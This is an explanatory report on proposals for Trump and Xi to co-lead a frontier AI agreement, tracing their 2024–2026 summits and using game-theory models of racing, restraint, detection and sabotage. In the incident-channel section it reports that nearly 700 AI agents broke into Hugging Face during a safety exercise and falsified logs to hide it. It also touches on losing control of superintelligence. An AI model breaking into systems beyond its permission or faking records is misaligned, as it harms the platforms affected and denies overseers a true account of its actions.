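# Persuading heads of state to co-lead an AI treaty: incentives beyond money and the case for a US–China initiative

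## What are the two leaders being asked to do, and what have they agreed so far?

Campaigners and policy analysts have proposed that the presidents of the United States and China, currently Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, should together launch an international agreement on the most advanced artificial intelligence and then bring other countries into it. The several versions of this proposal all follow that order, but they differ considerably on what the agreement would contain. One campaign calls the proposal the "Deal of the Century" for AI.

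An agreement of this sort would concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Many proponents worry most about a later stage, superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental work. Since September 2026, however, the Trump administration has used "super intelligence", or SI, to mean AI in general, because Trump thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. An "SI incident" in a White House document may therefore be a fault in an ordinary AI program of today, and an "SI dialogue" may not concern superintelligence in the earlier sense.

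### Why these two countries, and why their presidents

The case for starting with the United States and China rests on their lead in building frontier AI. *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that Trump described the two as the only leading players in the field, with the United States first. A pact that left out either country would not bind one of the leading developers. If both joined, smaller producers would find it harder to argue that their own restraint merely helps someone else.

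Each government also has partners it could bring along. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July 2026 with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. The United States has its allies, as well as export controls that restrict sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to China. A two-country start may also suit Trump better than the alternatives, because a pact between two presidents is not a UN body. In September he told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

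One reason to approach the presidents directly, rather than through their ministries, is that American officials below Trump disagree, so winning over one department may achieve little. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has favored selling American chips to China, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has taken a harder line, and Trump has acknowledged both views, as KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported. When reporters asked about the split, Bessent replied that everyone was "committed to following President Trump's instructions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xi's hold on Chinese policy is, if anything, firmer than Trump's on American policy.

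The drawback is that an arrangement that depends on the rapport between Trump and Xi has no obvious way of outliving it, unless they give it staff, procedures and a text. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen in November that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge of things", according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, but Trump has about two years left in office. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, told CBS News in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* that the September summit's emphasis on working-level contacts suggested an effort to make stability more durable.

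### From a statement to a treaty

"Agreement" covers instruments of very different strength. The weakest is a political understanding, a statement of shared intent between leaders that is not legally binding. Two presidents can reach one in conversation, without writing it down.

An executive agreement is an international commitment that a US president makes without a Senate treaty vote. It can bind the country under international law, but a successor can drop it more easily than a treaty. Barack Obama brought the United States into the Paris climate agreement this way, and Donald Trump has since withdrawn the country twice.

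A treaty is a binding written agreement between states. In US law, the word covers only agreements that need the consent of two thirds of the Senate, which is 67 votes if all 100 senators take part. New START, the 2010 nuclear arms treaty with Russia, got 71. The two senses cause some confusion because international lawyers would also class many executive agreements as treaties. A campaigner who calls for an "AI treaty" could be using the word in either sense.

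An agreement's scope is separate from its legal strength. A narrow deal would address a few shared dangers, such as terrorist misuse, AI incidents or nuclear command, and leave the competition in place. A broad deal would limit or halt the development of the most advanced AI. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed to the UN Security Council in September that governments start with a narrow agreement. As Roytburg summarized it, they would first settle small things that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. They would then build verification systems, which let each side check that the other is keeping the agreement, and after that a global alert system. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, called in November for much broader limits, including a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, though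 she addressed Congress and not the two presidents.

A deal could be narrow and still be a full treaty, or be broad and begin as a single sentence in a communiqué. A word like "guardrails" in a news report therefore doesn't tell readers how much an agreement covers or how binding it is.

Much of the argument for a joint initiative depends on non-financial incentives, which are reasons for a leader to act other than personal financial gain or an economic concession to the country. Examples are legacy, status, fear, belief and political survival. Looser chip controls, which Roytburg listed among Xi's top requests for the September summit, are an economic concession and so don't count, and neither do the 200 Boeing aircraft that China approved for purchase in May. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that Xi told Trump in Shenzhen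 that his efforts on the relationship would "go down in history". That is an appeal to legacy, though nobody outside can say with confidence whether such words move Trump.

An economic concession can also help a leader politically. A Chinese promise to buy soybeans, for example, helps a president whose party has just lost ground in the midterm elections.

### The record before 2026

The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, under President Joe Biden. They issued no joint statement. The American side called the exchange candid and constructive and said it had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese side said it had protested American restrictions on China's AI industry and supported a leading role for the UN. The two sides therefore came with different priorities, with China's focused largely on chips. No second round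 followed while Biden was in office, for reasons that analysts still debate.

Biden and Xi got further in Lima on 16 November 2024. They affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and added that both countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. This was a narrow political understanding. It did not define human control or include any means of verification, and it did not require either military to change anything. But both governments recorded the commitment in closely matching words in their written accounts of the meeting, which is not true of most later items.

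After returning to office in January 2025, Trump first met Xi on 30 October that year, in South Korea. They spent most of the meeting on tariffs, fentanyl and rare earths, but Xi also proposed cooperating on a list of issues that included AI, telecom fraud, money laundering and infectious disease. The Diplomat's *Trump, Xi Tackle Trade War in 'Truly Great Meeting'* (2025) reports that it was unclear how the White House had responded. It also reports that several informal deals had already collapsed that year because the two sides disagreed about what the terms were, a caution that applies to nearly everything since.

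### Beijing, May 2026

Talks on AI resumed during Trump's visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, but the main American document on the visit has no item on AI. That document, the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), covers Iran, North Korea, two new boards for trade and investment, rare earths, aircraft, beef and poultry. CSIS, a think tank in Washington, pointed out in *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* that neither government's official summary of the meeting mentioned the two countries' rivalry over technology. CSIS listed AI among the subjects that the leaders had discussed only lightly.

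What is known about the AI discussions in Beijing comes from officials' spoken remarks. On the flight home, Trump confirmed that AI guardrails had been on the agenda, along with the H200, an Nvidia chip that American companies may sell to China under license, according to The Next Web (2026). Bessent spoke on CNBC about a new dialogue, and the press described an agreement to discuss safety protocols. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) relays what Reuters had learned by July, that the talks were planned for September, before Xi's visit to Washington, and would be the first on AI under Trump.

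The two governments also described the summit as a whole differently. Liu (2026), a China specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, compared the readouts and found that Washington promoted deals while Beijing promoted a doctrine, a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". In May the White House said this relationship would be based on fairness and reciprocity. By September both the American and Chinese versions also included respect. So official American wording on the relationship can change from one summit to the next, at least when the US gives up little by changing it.

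### Washington, September 2026

The September summit produced the only AI commitments of Trump's second term that both governments have put in writing. It also produced many conflicting statements.

In the days before the summit, Bessent met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that bear on national security. On 24 September China's commerce ministry announced that the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI. It was the first under Trump, since the two countries had already held one in Geneva. That morning Trump posted that super intelligence would be a big topic at the summit, but that he wanted to leave it exactly where it was. He wrote that China held the same position and added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the US Department of Justice. A few hours later Xi stood beside him at the White House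 and said that the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI under human control. The Hindustan Times' *'Respect, fairness, reciprocity'*, citing the Chinese readout, reported that Xi used the talks to urge the two countries to draw on each other's strengths in AI and to prevent its misuse together.

After the talks, the two sides published their results in separate documents. The American document is the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). According to the passage quoted in The Korea Times's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the two countries "established the U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November 2026, and agreed to create a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Chinese document, Xinhua's *China and the United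 States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), lists AI seventh among the eight results.

The Chinese and American texts match in substance. Both include the incident channel and a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits". The negotiators probably agreed on a common sentence, and each government then made small changes to it. The Chinese text uses "AI" where the American text uses "SI", and it places the next exchange "in" November rather than "by" November.

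The White House went further on the name, announcing that the two sides had agreed to use "super intelligence". The Chinese list does not confirm this. According to Al Bayan's *واشنطن وبكين تتعاونان لمعالجة الحوادث المتعلقة بالذكاء الاصطناعي*, a report from the United Arab Emirates, a Chinese spokesperson said only that China attaches importance to the American position on the name and respects the Americans' choice of wording, which politely leaves the matter open. Disagreement over a label does little harm by itself, but it shows how far one government's account of a shared view can go beyond what the other will confirm.

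Neither text explains what the incident channel is for. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. Specialists interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* suggested what it might cover. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought one likely trigger would be an AI agent, a program that acts on its own over many steps, breaking into websites or other internet resources in either country. Nearly 700 agents running on OpenAI models had recently penetrated Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide it. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on incidents that do grave physical or economic damage, such as an AI system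 accidentally launching a cyberattack that knocks a hospital offline. His Brookings colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI, and argued that the two presidents should be told quickly about anything touching nuclear command.

Triolo also said that each government would first need domestic rules requiring its major AI companies to report serious incidents, since otherwise it might have nothing to pass on. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other and assign the job to technical staff. The September texts include none of this, so the leaders agreed only on the intention to have a channel.

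Trump made clear that he had not agreed to slow down. On 26 September he told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News reported. He said China wanted to stop American progress because the Americans were ahead by at least a year, perhaps a year and a half, and added, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." Two days earlier he had written that China, like him, wanted to leave things as they were. These two descriptions of the Chinese position can hardly both be right. The Chinese list supports neither, since it contains no request for a halt and no endorsement of a hands-off approach.

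### Shenzhen, November 2026

The next meeting took place in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Bessent had set out American expectations nine days earlier in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said the Dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is the fullest public description of what the Dialogue might do. All of it falls within a narrow deal, and Bessent warned in the same speech against illusions about the differences between the two countries.

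The competition continued in the meantime. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened its rules on access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centers abroad. One of the new restrictions took effect on the day the presidents met.

In a talk of about an hour, Xi said that the two countries should coordinate more closely to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it always under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which followed the official Xinhua report. The Chinese readout also said that both sides pledged greater cooperation on AI and promised an action plan for the relationship as a whole. 24 Chasa's *Доналд Тръмп*, a Bulgarian report that seems to draw on the Chinese account, says that Trump himself favors wider cooperation on AI. The Chinese foreign ministry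 gave no details or timeline for the action plan, and its readout did not mention chip controls (*As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand*, 2026).

Trump made his own announcement a day later, in the White House briefing room. He said the trouble with super intelligence was that it might be "too super", so he and Xi had agreed that "we're going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us." A report from the public broadcaster NPR, carried by KJZZ, called this a new move for a president who had insisted that regulation would hold back American innovation and help China. Trump did not say what the guardrails would be, when negotiators would draft them or how they would apply to either country.

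Trump's tone had clearly changed since September, and observers have offered several explanations, including a run of technology outages in the United States. There is much less evidence that his policy changed. He had refused to put on brakes, but guardrails don't require them, since a country can agree to tell its rival about runaway AI agents, or to keep a human in charge of missiles, and still build models as fast as it can. At the same appearance in November he said, "Whoever wins SI wins." A day or two before, in Shenzhen, he had told the APEC summit that the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" of the technology, while allowing that "we have to watch it", as VOA reported. Joint guardrails were not a new subject either. By his own account, he had discussed guardrails in Beijing in May. Between September and November he dropped the claim that American law enforcement was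 guardrail enough, but he kept the aim of staying ahead, and no statement of his commits the United States to a broad deal.

The one specific point came from Bessent, who told CNBC, also on 20 November, that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". On its face this goes well beyond the Lima understanding of 2024, which promised human control only over the decision to use nuclear weapons. But in the same interview Bessent also said that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and that both sides agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. A rule about any military decision would cover even a single drone choosing a target, whereas a rule about launching major operations would probably change little, since it is hard to think of a government that now lets software start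 a war. It is unclear which version Xi agreed to, because the only public account is Bessent's.

VOA reported the following week that no written statement released after the talks contained the point about military AI. By then the White House had issued its own document on the trip, *President Trump Brings Home Billions in Economic Growth and Strengthens America's Security* (2026), dated 20 November. In the Chinese account, Xi's line about human control of AI is general and does not mention armed forces. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported on 28 November that neither side had yet explained how the arrangement would work.

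The missing text is more striking because Trump and Xi did agree to one on nuclear weapons that week. In Shenzhen, they and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, issued a joint declaration that reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Analysts thought the declaration vague, but anyone can hold the three governments to its wording. Officials may have run out of time on military AI, or Bessent may have described a conversation more firmly than the Chinese side would have. There isn't enough evidence to tell which. Either way, the point on military AI is for now weaker than the Lima understanding, even though it sounds stronger.

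### What is due next

Both governments had written that the Dialogue would meet in November, but it is uncertain whether it did. The Korea Times took the September wording to refer to the presidents' own meeting in Shenzhen, which Bessent had said beforehand would "advance" the Dialogue. If that meeting counts, the two sides kept to their timetable. The Dialogue could instead mean officials and technical experts comparing how they test models, but neither the Chinese accounts of Shenzhen nor Trump and Bessent's later remarks mention such a session. Neither government has announced that the incident channel is working.

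Trump and Xi expect to hold their fourth meeting of 2026 at the G20 summit, which Trump is hosting at his golf club near Miami in mid-December. A Reuters report carried by AsiaOne listed two topics for that meeting, tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods in each direction and the future of the trade truce, which expires on 10 January 2027. It did not list AI. Joint AI guardrails could still come up, since the two leaders have discussed AI at each of their meetings this year, but neither government has promised a text for Miami.

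## When would two rivals gain more from a joint agreement than from racing?

Trump and Xi could both prefer a joint agreement to an all-out race and still end up racing, because each fears holding back alone. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can be used to examine whether that fear makes a race unavoidable. Economists and AI researchers have built many models of the AI race, and they disagree more about which numbers to put into them than about the mathematics.

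### One table, two games

The table below uses invented numbers for illustration. Two countries each decide whether to restrain development of their most advanced AI or to race. Each cell gives country A's payoff first and country B's second, and higher numbers are better.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Country A does best by copying whatever B does. If B restrains, A gets 4 by restraining and 3 by racing. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by restraining. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, or a trust dilemma. Two hunters can bring down a stag together, but if one leaves to chase a rabbit, the one still waiting for the stag gets nothing. Joint restraint and joint racing are both stable, meaning that neither country gains by departing from them alone.

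Let p be the probability A's leader assigns to B showing restraint. Restraint then gives him 4p on average, while racing yields 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p. Restraint does at least as well as racing only if p is at least 2/3. A leader who is 60% sure that his rival will show restraint should therefore race, even though he would prefer the deal.

Now suppose that a side racing alone gets 5. Racing then yields 5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 3p, while keeping the agreement yields 4p, which is at least as much only if p is 2 or more. Since a probability can't exceed 1, no amount of trust makes keeping the agreement the better choice. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at the RAND Corporation in 1950. Each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 2 when they could have had 4.

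Rapport between Trump and Xi could therefore solve a stag hunt, but not a prisoner's dilemma, which requires changing the payoffs. Much of the argument over an AI treaty is about whether racing alone has a payoff closer to 3 or to 5.

### Is a lead decisive, and is it safe to have one?

The highest estimates come from people who expect superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, to settle the military balance. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that those who have it "will wield complete dominance over those who don't". According to *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), such dominance would require a sudden leap in military capability, because under gradual progress other states could keep up or interfere in time. The technology would also have to undermine a rival's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons.

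Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, doubted that the United States could keep very powerful AI to itself. Export controls had slowed China, but they had also pushed Chinese researchers to get more out of each chip, and a tenfold increase in computing power improves performance by much less than tenfold. On this view, the United States can only delay China from getting very powerful AI, and racing alone is worth something closer to 3. They wrote in April 2025, which is a long time ago in this field, and Trump claimed this September that the United States led by at least a year. But their argument requires only that China eventually gets very powerful AI, even if American systems stay better.

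A lead is also worth less if the country that holds it can't control what it has built. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, presents this as a short calculation. Let W be the value of winning and D the damage of a catastrophe, both measured against a world in which nobody builds superintelligence, and let q be the chance that the winner loses control of its system. The expected value of building alone is (1 − q)W − qD, and the value of joint restraint is zero. Restraint is therefore better than building alone once q exceeds W/(W + D). That threshold is 10% if D is nine times W, and 50% if the two are equal.

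But a risk just over that line only makes a deal conceivable. If losing the race is as bad as winning it is good, as the post assumes, a leader should hold back only if p is at least (1 − q)W/(qD). Here p is the chance that the rival also holds back, and q is the risk of catastrophe. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as victory is good, a 10% risk would still require complete certainty that the rival will hold back. At a 20% risk, a 44% chance would be enough.

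Katzke and Futerman argue that the premise behind racing is also a reason not to race. A technology that could overwhelm any army would also threaten the state that built it if it escaped control, and a sudden leap in capability would leave very little time to develop controls. A nuclear-armed rival who expected the leap would have a reason to attack before it happened. Even under control, such a system might give the few people who ran it enough power to end democracy at home. Their payoffs, read as their argument requires, are 10 each for joint restraint, 1 each for joint racing, 2 for racing alone and 0 for restraining alone. If p is the chance that the rival restrains, a leader does at least as well by restraining when 10p is at least 1 + p, so one chance in nine is enough. This is why they think checks on compliance could be far from perfect. However, their numbers are as invented as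 those in the table above, and the threshold is low only because of the wide gap between 10 and 1.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) tried not to take sides in their RAND paper, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. In their model, two countries choose once and simultaneously between a baseline program and an accelerated one, and exactly one of them gets AGI. First place is worth A and second place B. If a country stays at baseline while its rival accelerates, its chance of coming first falls from one half to x. If either country accelerates, both lose c because of the danger. A country whose rival stays at baseline therefore gains by accelerating when (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c.

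In an example with invented figures, first place is worth 10, second place is worth 2, and accelerating raises a country's chance of first place from 50% to 80%. The expected gain from accelerating is 0.3 × 8, or 2.4. The two countries face a prisoner's dilemma if the expected loss from catastrophe is below 2.4, and a stag hunt if it is above.

Joint racing remains stable however terrible the catastrophe because the model assumes that c is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. A country whose rival is already accelerating therefore can't reduce c by being careful. Abraham and colleagues also assume that both governments view the risks and rewards the same way, and they name differing perceptions as a limitation of the model.

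*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), from which many of these models descend, doesn't let its players call off the race. Several teams compete to build the first AI and decide only how much safety to give up for speed. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains, the contest happens once and disaster can strike only when it ends. Disaster becomes more likely with more teams and with more enmity between them. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds something similar among companies. Beyond a critical number of competitors, firms race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off. Both results lend some support to starting with two countries, but they also suggest that a pact between two would come under strain if countries outside it caught up.

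### The case for racing

Racing can be the prudent choice, as Katzke and Futerman, who oppose it, show with a constructed example. The United States is on the verge of superintelligence. It estimates a 10% chance of losing control of the system if it proceeds, and a 20% chance that China will go ahead if it holds back. It also considers a Chinese victory no better than losing control, so holding back is twice as dangerous as proceeding.

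The argument gets stronger if security depends on relative power. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a country's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. A country that pauses while its rival continues becomes less secure immediately, whereas the danger from uncontrolled AI comes later. According to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argued against a ban on superintelligence by pointing to Alibaba, whose chief executive had announced a roadmap toward the technology with more than $53 billion in investment.

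Restraint by one side may not even reduce the risk much. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three companies in a scenario borrowed from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. When the companies race, they go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses top human scientists in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe on the way. Under a common rule on the share of computing power that goes to research, the same progress takes 69 months and the chance of catastrophe is 4.1%. These figures are inputs and outputs of a scenario, not forecasts. When one company adopts the slower pace alone, its rivals slow down only partly, and much of the benefit is lost.

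Gan also looks at the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pledge on safety controls and audits that six AI and chip companies signed on 29 September. Because the accord doesn't limit each company's research effort, it does not slow the race in the model. A narrow deal between governments could have the same weakness.

The two countries may also be in what game theorists call deadlock, where both prefer joint racing to joint restraint. A leader might have this preference if they think that catastrophe is unlikely and that AI will bring enormous gains in medicine and wealth. If the table gave each country 5 for joint racing, they would have nothing to negotiate. A reader of the LessWrong post added a personal motive for racing, which is that rapid progress could let a leader live very much longer instead of dying of old age. The post's author doubted that many government leaders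 take this into account.

Most of these arguments are against one country holding back alone, whereas advocates of a joint initiative want both to act together. A treaty would aim to lower the 20% chance that China goes ahead in Katzke and Futerman's example. If a credible agreement cut that chance to 5%, holding back would become the safer course, but a weak agreement that left it at 15% would not be worth keeping. The formula in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* also has no term for a disaster that strikes both countries. Root (2026) added accumulating shared risks to a model of the race in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* and found that conditions for cooperation could appear.

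Deadlock is harder to resolve. A leader who thinks the danger is small and the prize is large can rationally prefer racing to an agreement, and only a change in those beliefs would persuade him otherwise.

### A reward for the leader himself

So far a leader's payoff has been the same as his country's. Suppose he also gets a personal reward L, such as a place in history, if both countries restrain, so that joint restraint pays him 4 + L. Racing while his rival restrains still pays 3, so he should restrain if (4 + L)p is at least 2 + p. An L of 1 lowers the threshold for p from 2/3 to 1/2, so a leader who is 60% sure that his rival will restrain would now sign instead of racing.

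If racing alone is worth 5, restraint is worthwhile when (4 + L)p is at least 2 + 3p. When L is 1, that requires certainty that the rival will restrain too. When L is 2, the required probability falls to 2/3, the same as in the original stag hunt. In principle, then, a large enough personal reward can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a problem of trust. Whether such rewards exist, and whether they are large enough, are questions for history and political science.

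Two things could spoil the effect even if they are. First, the reward may not depend on both countries holding back. If a leader collects L at the signing ceremony, he keeps it when he cheats afterward, so it adds the same amount to both of his options and the threshold doesn't change. A prize for signing might therefore produce a treaty without restraint. Second, winning the race may bring its own glory. If beating the other country carries a personal reward as large as the one for a deal, a leader who trusts his rival completely is as tempted to race as he was before.

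Both leaders also have to gain more from an agreement than from racing. A reward that motivates only Trump doesn't change Xi's payoffs, though it may make Xi more confident that Trump is serious about an agreement.

### Catching a cheat

Detection also changes the payoffs. Suppose each country catches the other cheating with probability d, and both race once cheating is detected. If racing alone is worth 5, a country that cheats gets 5 if it goes unnoticed and 2 if it is caught, or 5 − 3d on average. The honest country gets 0 if it misses the cheating and 2 if it catches the other, or 2d on average.

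A leader who is sure that his rival is honest gets 4 by keeping the deal and 5 − 3d by cheating, so he will cheat unless d is above 1/3. Below that, no deal is possible without a personal reward. Above 1/3, a leader who is unsure of his rival should keep the deal if 4p + 2d(1 − p) is at least (5 − 3d)p + 2(1 − p), which simplifies to p ≥ 2(1 − d)/(1 + d). If the odds of catching a cheat are even (d = 1/2), the threshold for p is 2/3. If d is 0.8, the threshold falls to 2/9, because good detection reduces the temptation to cheat and protects the side that doesn't. A personal reward can also make up for some weakness in inspection. With d at 1/2 and L at 1, the threshold is 0.4 instead of 2/3.

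Detecting cheating on AI is a separate and difficult problem. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) show that the speed of detection matters as well as the odds. They model two firms whose capabilities can get ahead of safety research, which advances at a fixed rate. The further ahead of safety research the leading firm gets, the greater the risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. If the risk is low, both firms race. If it is high, both firms can keep pacing (holding capability in step with safety) even when neither can see the other's unreleased models. In between, pacing lasts only if each firm learns of the other's internal progress soon enough, since a firm that races unseen for long enough builds a lead that its rival can't close. The model is about companies, but Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

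When Abraham and colleagues let the two countries in the RAND work choose repeatedly, the threat of future racing can keep both careful, provided that careful development also benefits them more in the meantime. The threat weakens as AGI gets close because the countries have less future cooperation left to lose. An agreement should therefore be easier to keep if the two countries make it well before either expects to win.

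However, more information isn't always better. *Racing to the precipice* reports in its abstract that, surprisingly, teams run greater risks the more they know about each other. In *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Robert Trager and co-authors later found that rivals compete less when they discover they are far apart, but cut corners to win when they discover they are close. They also found that races are generally more dangerous when a small lead greatly improves the chance of winning. If the US–China Dialogue ever led the two governments to compare the strength of their best models, the comparison could calm or alarm them, depending on what they learned.

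*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) uses a different model, in which firms that stop can never restart and each is unsure whether its rival is the kind that never stops. Firms with little trust in each other race until disaster comes, while a great deal of trust makes endless racing rare. At middling levels of trust, faster detection can at first do harm, because each firm loses little by waiting to see whether the other will stop first.

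### Sabotage in place of a signature

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes a way to make racing alone less attractive without a treaty. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, a state that bids for AI dominance should expect its rivals to sabotage the project through cyberattacks or, if necessary, attacks on its data centers. In the table, sabotage that lowers a lone racer's payoff from 5 to 2 has the same effect as being caught. If sabotage succeeds more than a third of the time, racing alone no longer beats joint restraint.

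A government that relies on sabotage instead of inspection still needs much the same detection that a treaty would, because it has to know that a rival is racing before it can intervene. It must also be willing to attack a nuclear power. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt to superintelligence, argued in 2025 that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) would need changes before it met the conditions for deterrence.

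The larger worry is that a race could lead to war. Katzke and Futerman think a country that fell behind might strike its rival's AI facilities, gambling that it could keep the strike limited, and that it would have to act before the dangerous system existed. Brundage and Werner warned that if Beijing came to see American AI as a threat to the Communist Party's rule, it might cut corners on safety or bring forward plans to invade Taiwan. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also argues that a race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to end in war.

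Deterrence and agreement could also work together. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a threat of sabotage may buy time and that cooperation makes better use of that time. They rank the four outcomes in the same order as the table's 4, 3, 2 and 0.

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, RAND, 2026) proposes that the United States make itself resilient enough to avoid strategic disaster whatever course AI takes, rather than try to win the race or limit it. Resilience would help a deal indirectly by raising the payoff of restraining alone. If that payoff rose from 0 to 1, the threshold in the stag hunt would fall from 2/3 to 1/2. If the payoff of racing alone were 5, resilience would not be enough, because even a leader certain of his rival's restraint would do better by racing.

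### Should the side that is ahead sign?

The table treats the two countries as equals, but Trump doesn't think they are. In September he said that a leading country doesn't open up to its rival, which makes sense if the leader expects to win most races. Suppose joint racing pays the leader 3 and racing alone pays it 3.5. It should then restrain only if 4p is at least 3.5p + 3(1 − p), which means p must be at least 6/7. If joint racing pays it more than 4, it won't sign however much it trusts its rival.

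Roussel and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion. In their model, two states each choose to race or pause, and a racing winner has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure based on expert surveys. For evenly matched states in a winner-take-all race with little uncertainty about the technology, a joint pause is stable once a catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Joint racing is also stable until that ratio reaches about 8.9, so between the two thresholds the states face a stag hunt. Above that, each state would pause even if the other raced.

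If one state has an 88% chance of winning, it will join a pause however mild the catastrophe, because it can probably win without taking the risk. The state behind will join only if catastrophe is at least 3.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, since cutting corners is its best chance of catching up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some experimental evidence that those who fall behind cut corners on safety, though it studied people playing a game, not governments.

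The moratorium in Roussel and colleagues' model is rather unusual, however, because one side still wins safely in the end, and the country that was ahead keeps its better odds. A permanent ban on building superintelligence would remove the prize, and the leading country would probably no longer be eager for a deal. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, the leader gives up even more, because it waits for the follower to catch up. Trump's objection is reasonable against that kind of deal. It is much weaker against one that slows both countries and preserves the gap, though China has its own reasons to dislike signing while it is behind.

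An American president who expects the US lead in AI to shrink has a reason to reach an agreement while the US is still ahead, but one who expects the lead to become decisive has a reason to wait.

Jeremie Harris, an AI policy analyst known as a China hawk, offers the leading side a more practical reason to sign. NonZero's *The coming US-China rapprochement* reports the argument he made in July, after the Trump administration had kept two powerful American models off the market while it assessed their risks. Harris thought the caution was justified in principle, because he expected China to find ways around the safeguards on such models once they were released. But if Washington delayed models routinely, American companies would lose money and time, and China could use the delay to catch up. He therefore argues that the United States can remain cautious only if China is held back too. He sees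 two ways to do that: a treaty that both sides can verify and enforce, or "sub-threshold warfare", meaning hostile action short of open war to disrupt China's AI industry. He calls verification "very hard" but still thinks a treaty has to be considered.

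## Have rival powers led a wider treaty together before?

A treaty of the kind Harris has in mind would start with two rivals and then have to hold for every other country. Rivals have led such treaties before. The United States and the Soviet Union drafted the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons together in the 1960s, and the United States and China did much to bring about the Paris climate agreement of 2015. But the American plan of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control, from which one AI campaign takes its name, failed. That plan would have denied both sides the most powerful weapon in existence, whereas the two later agreements required far less of the countries that led them.

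### The Baruch Plan

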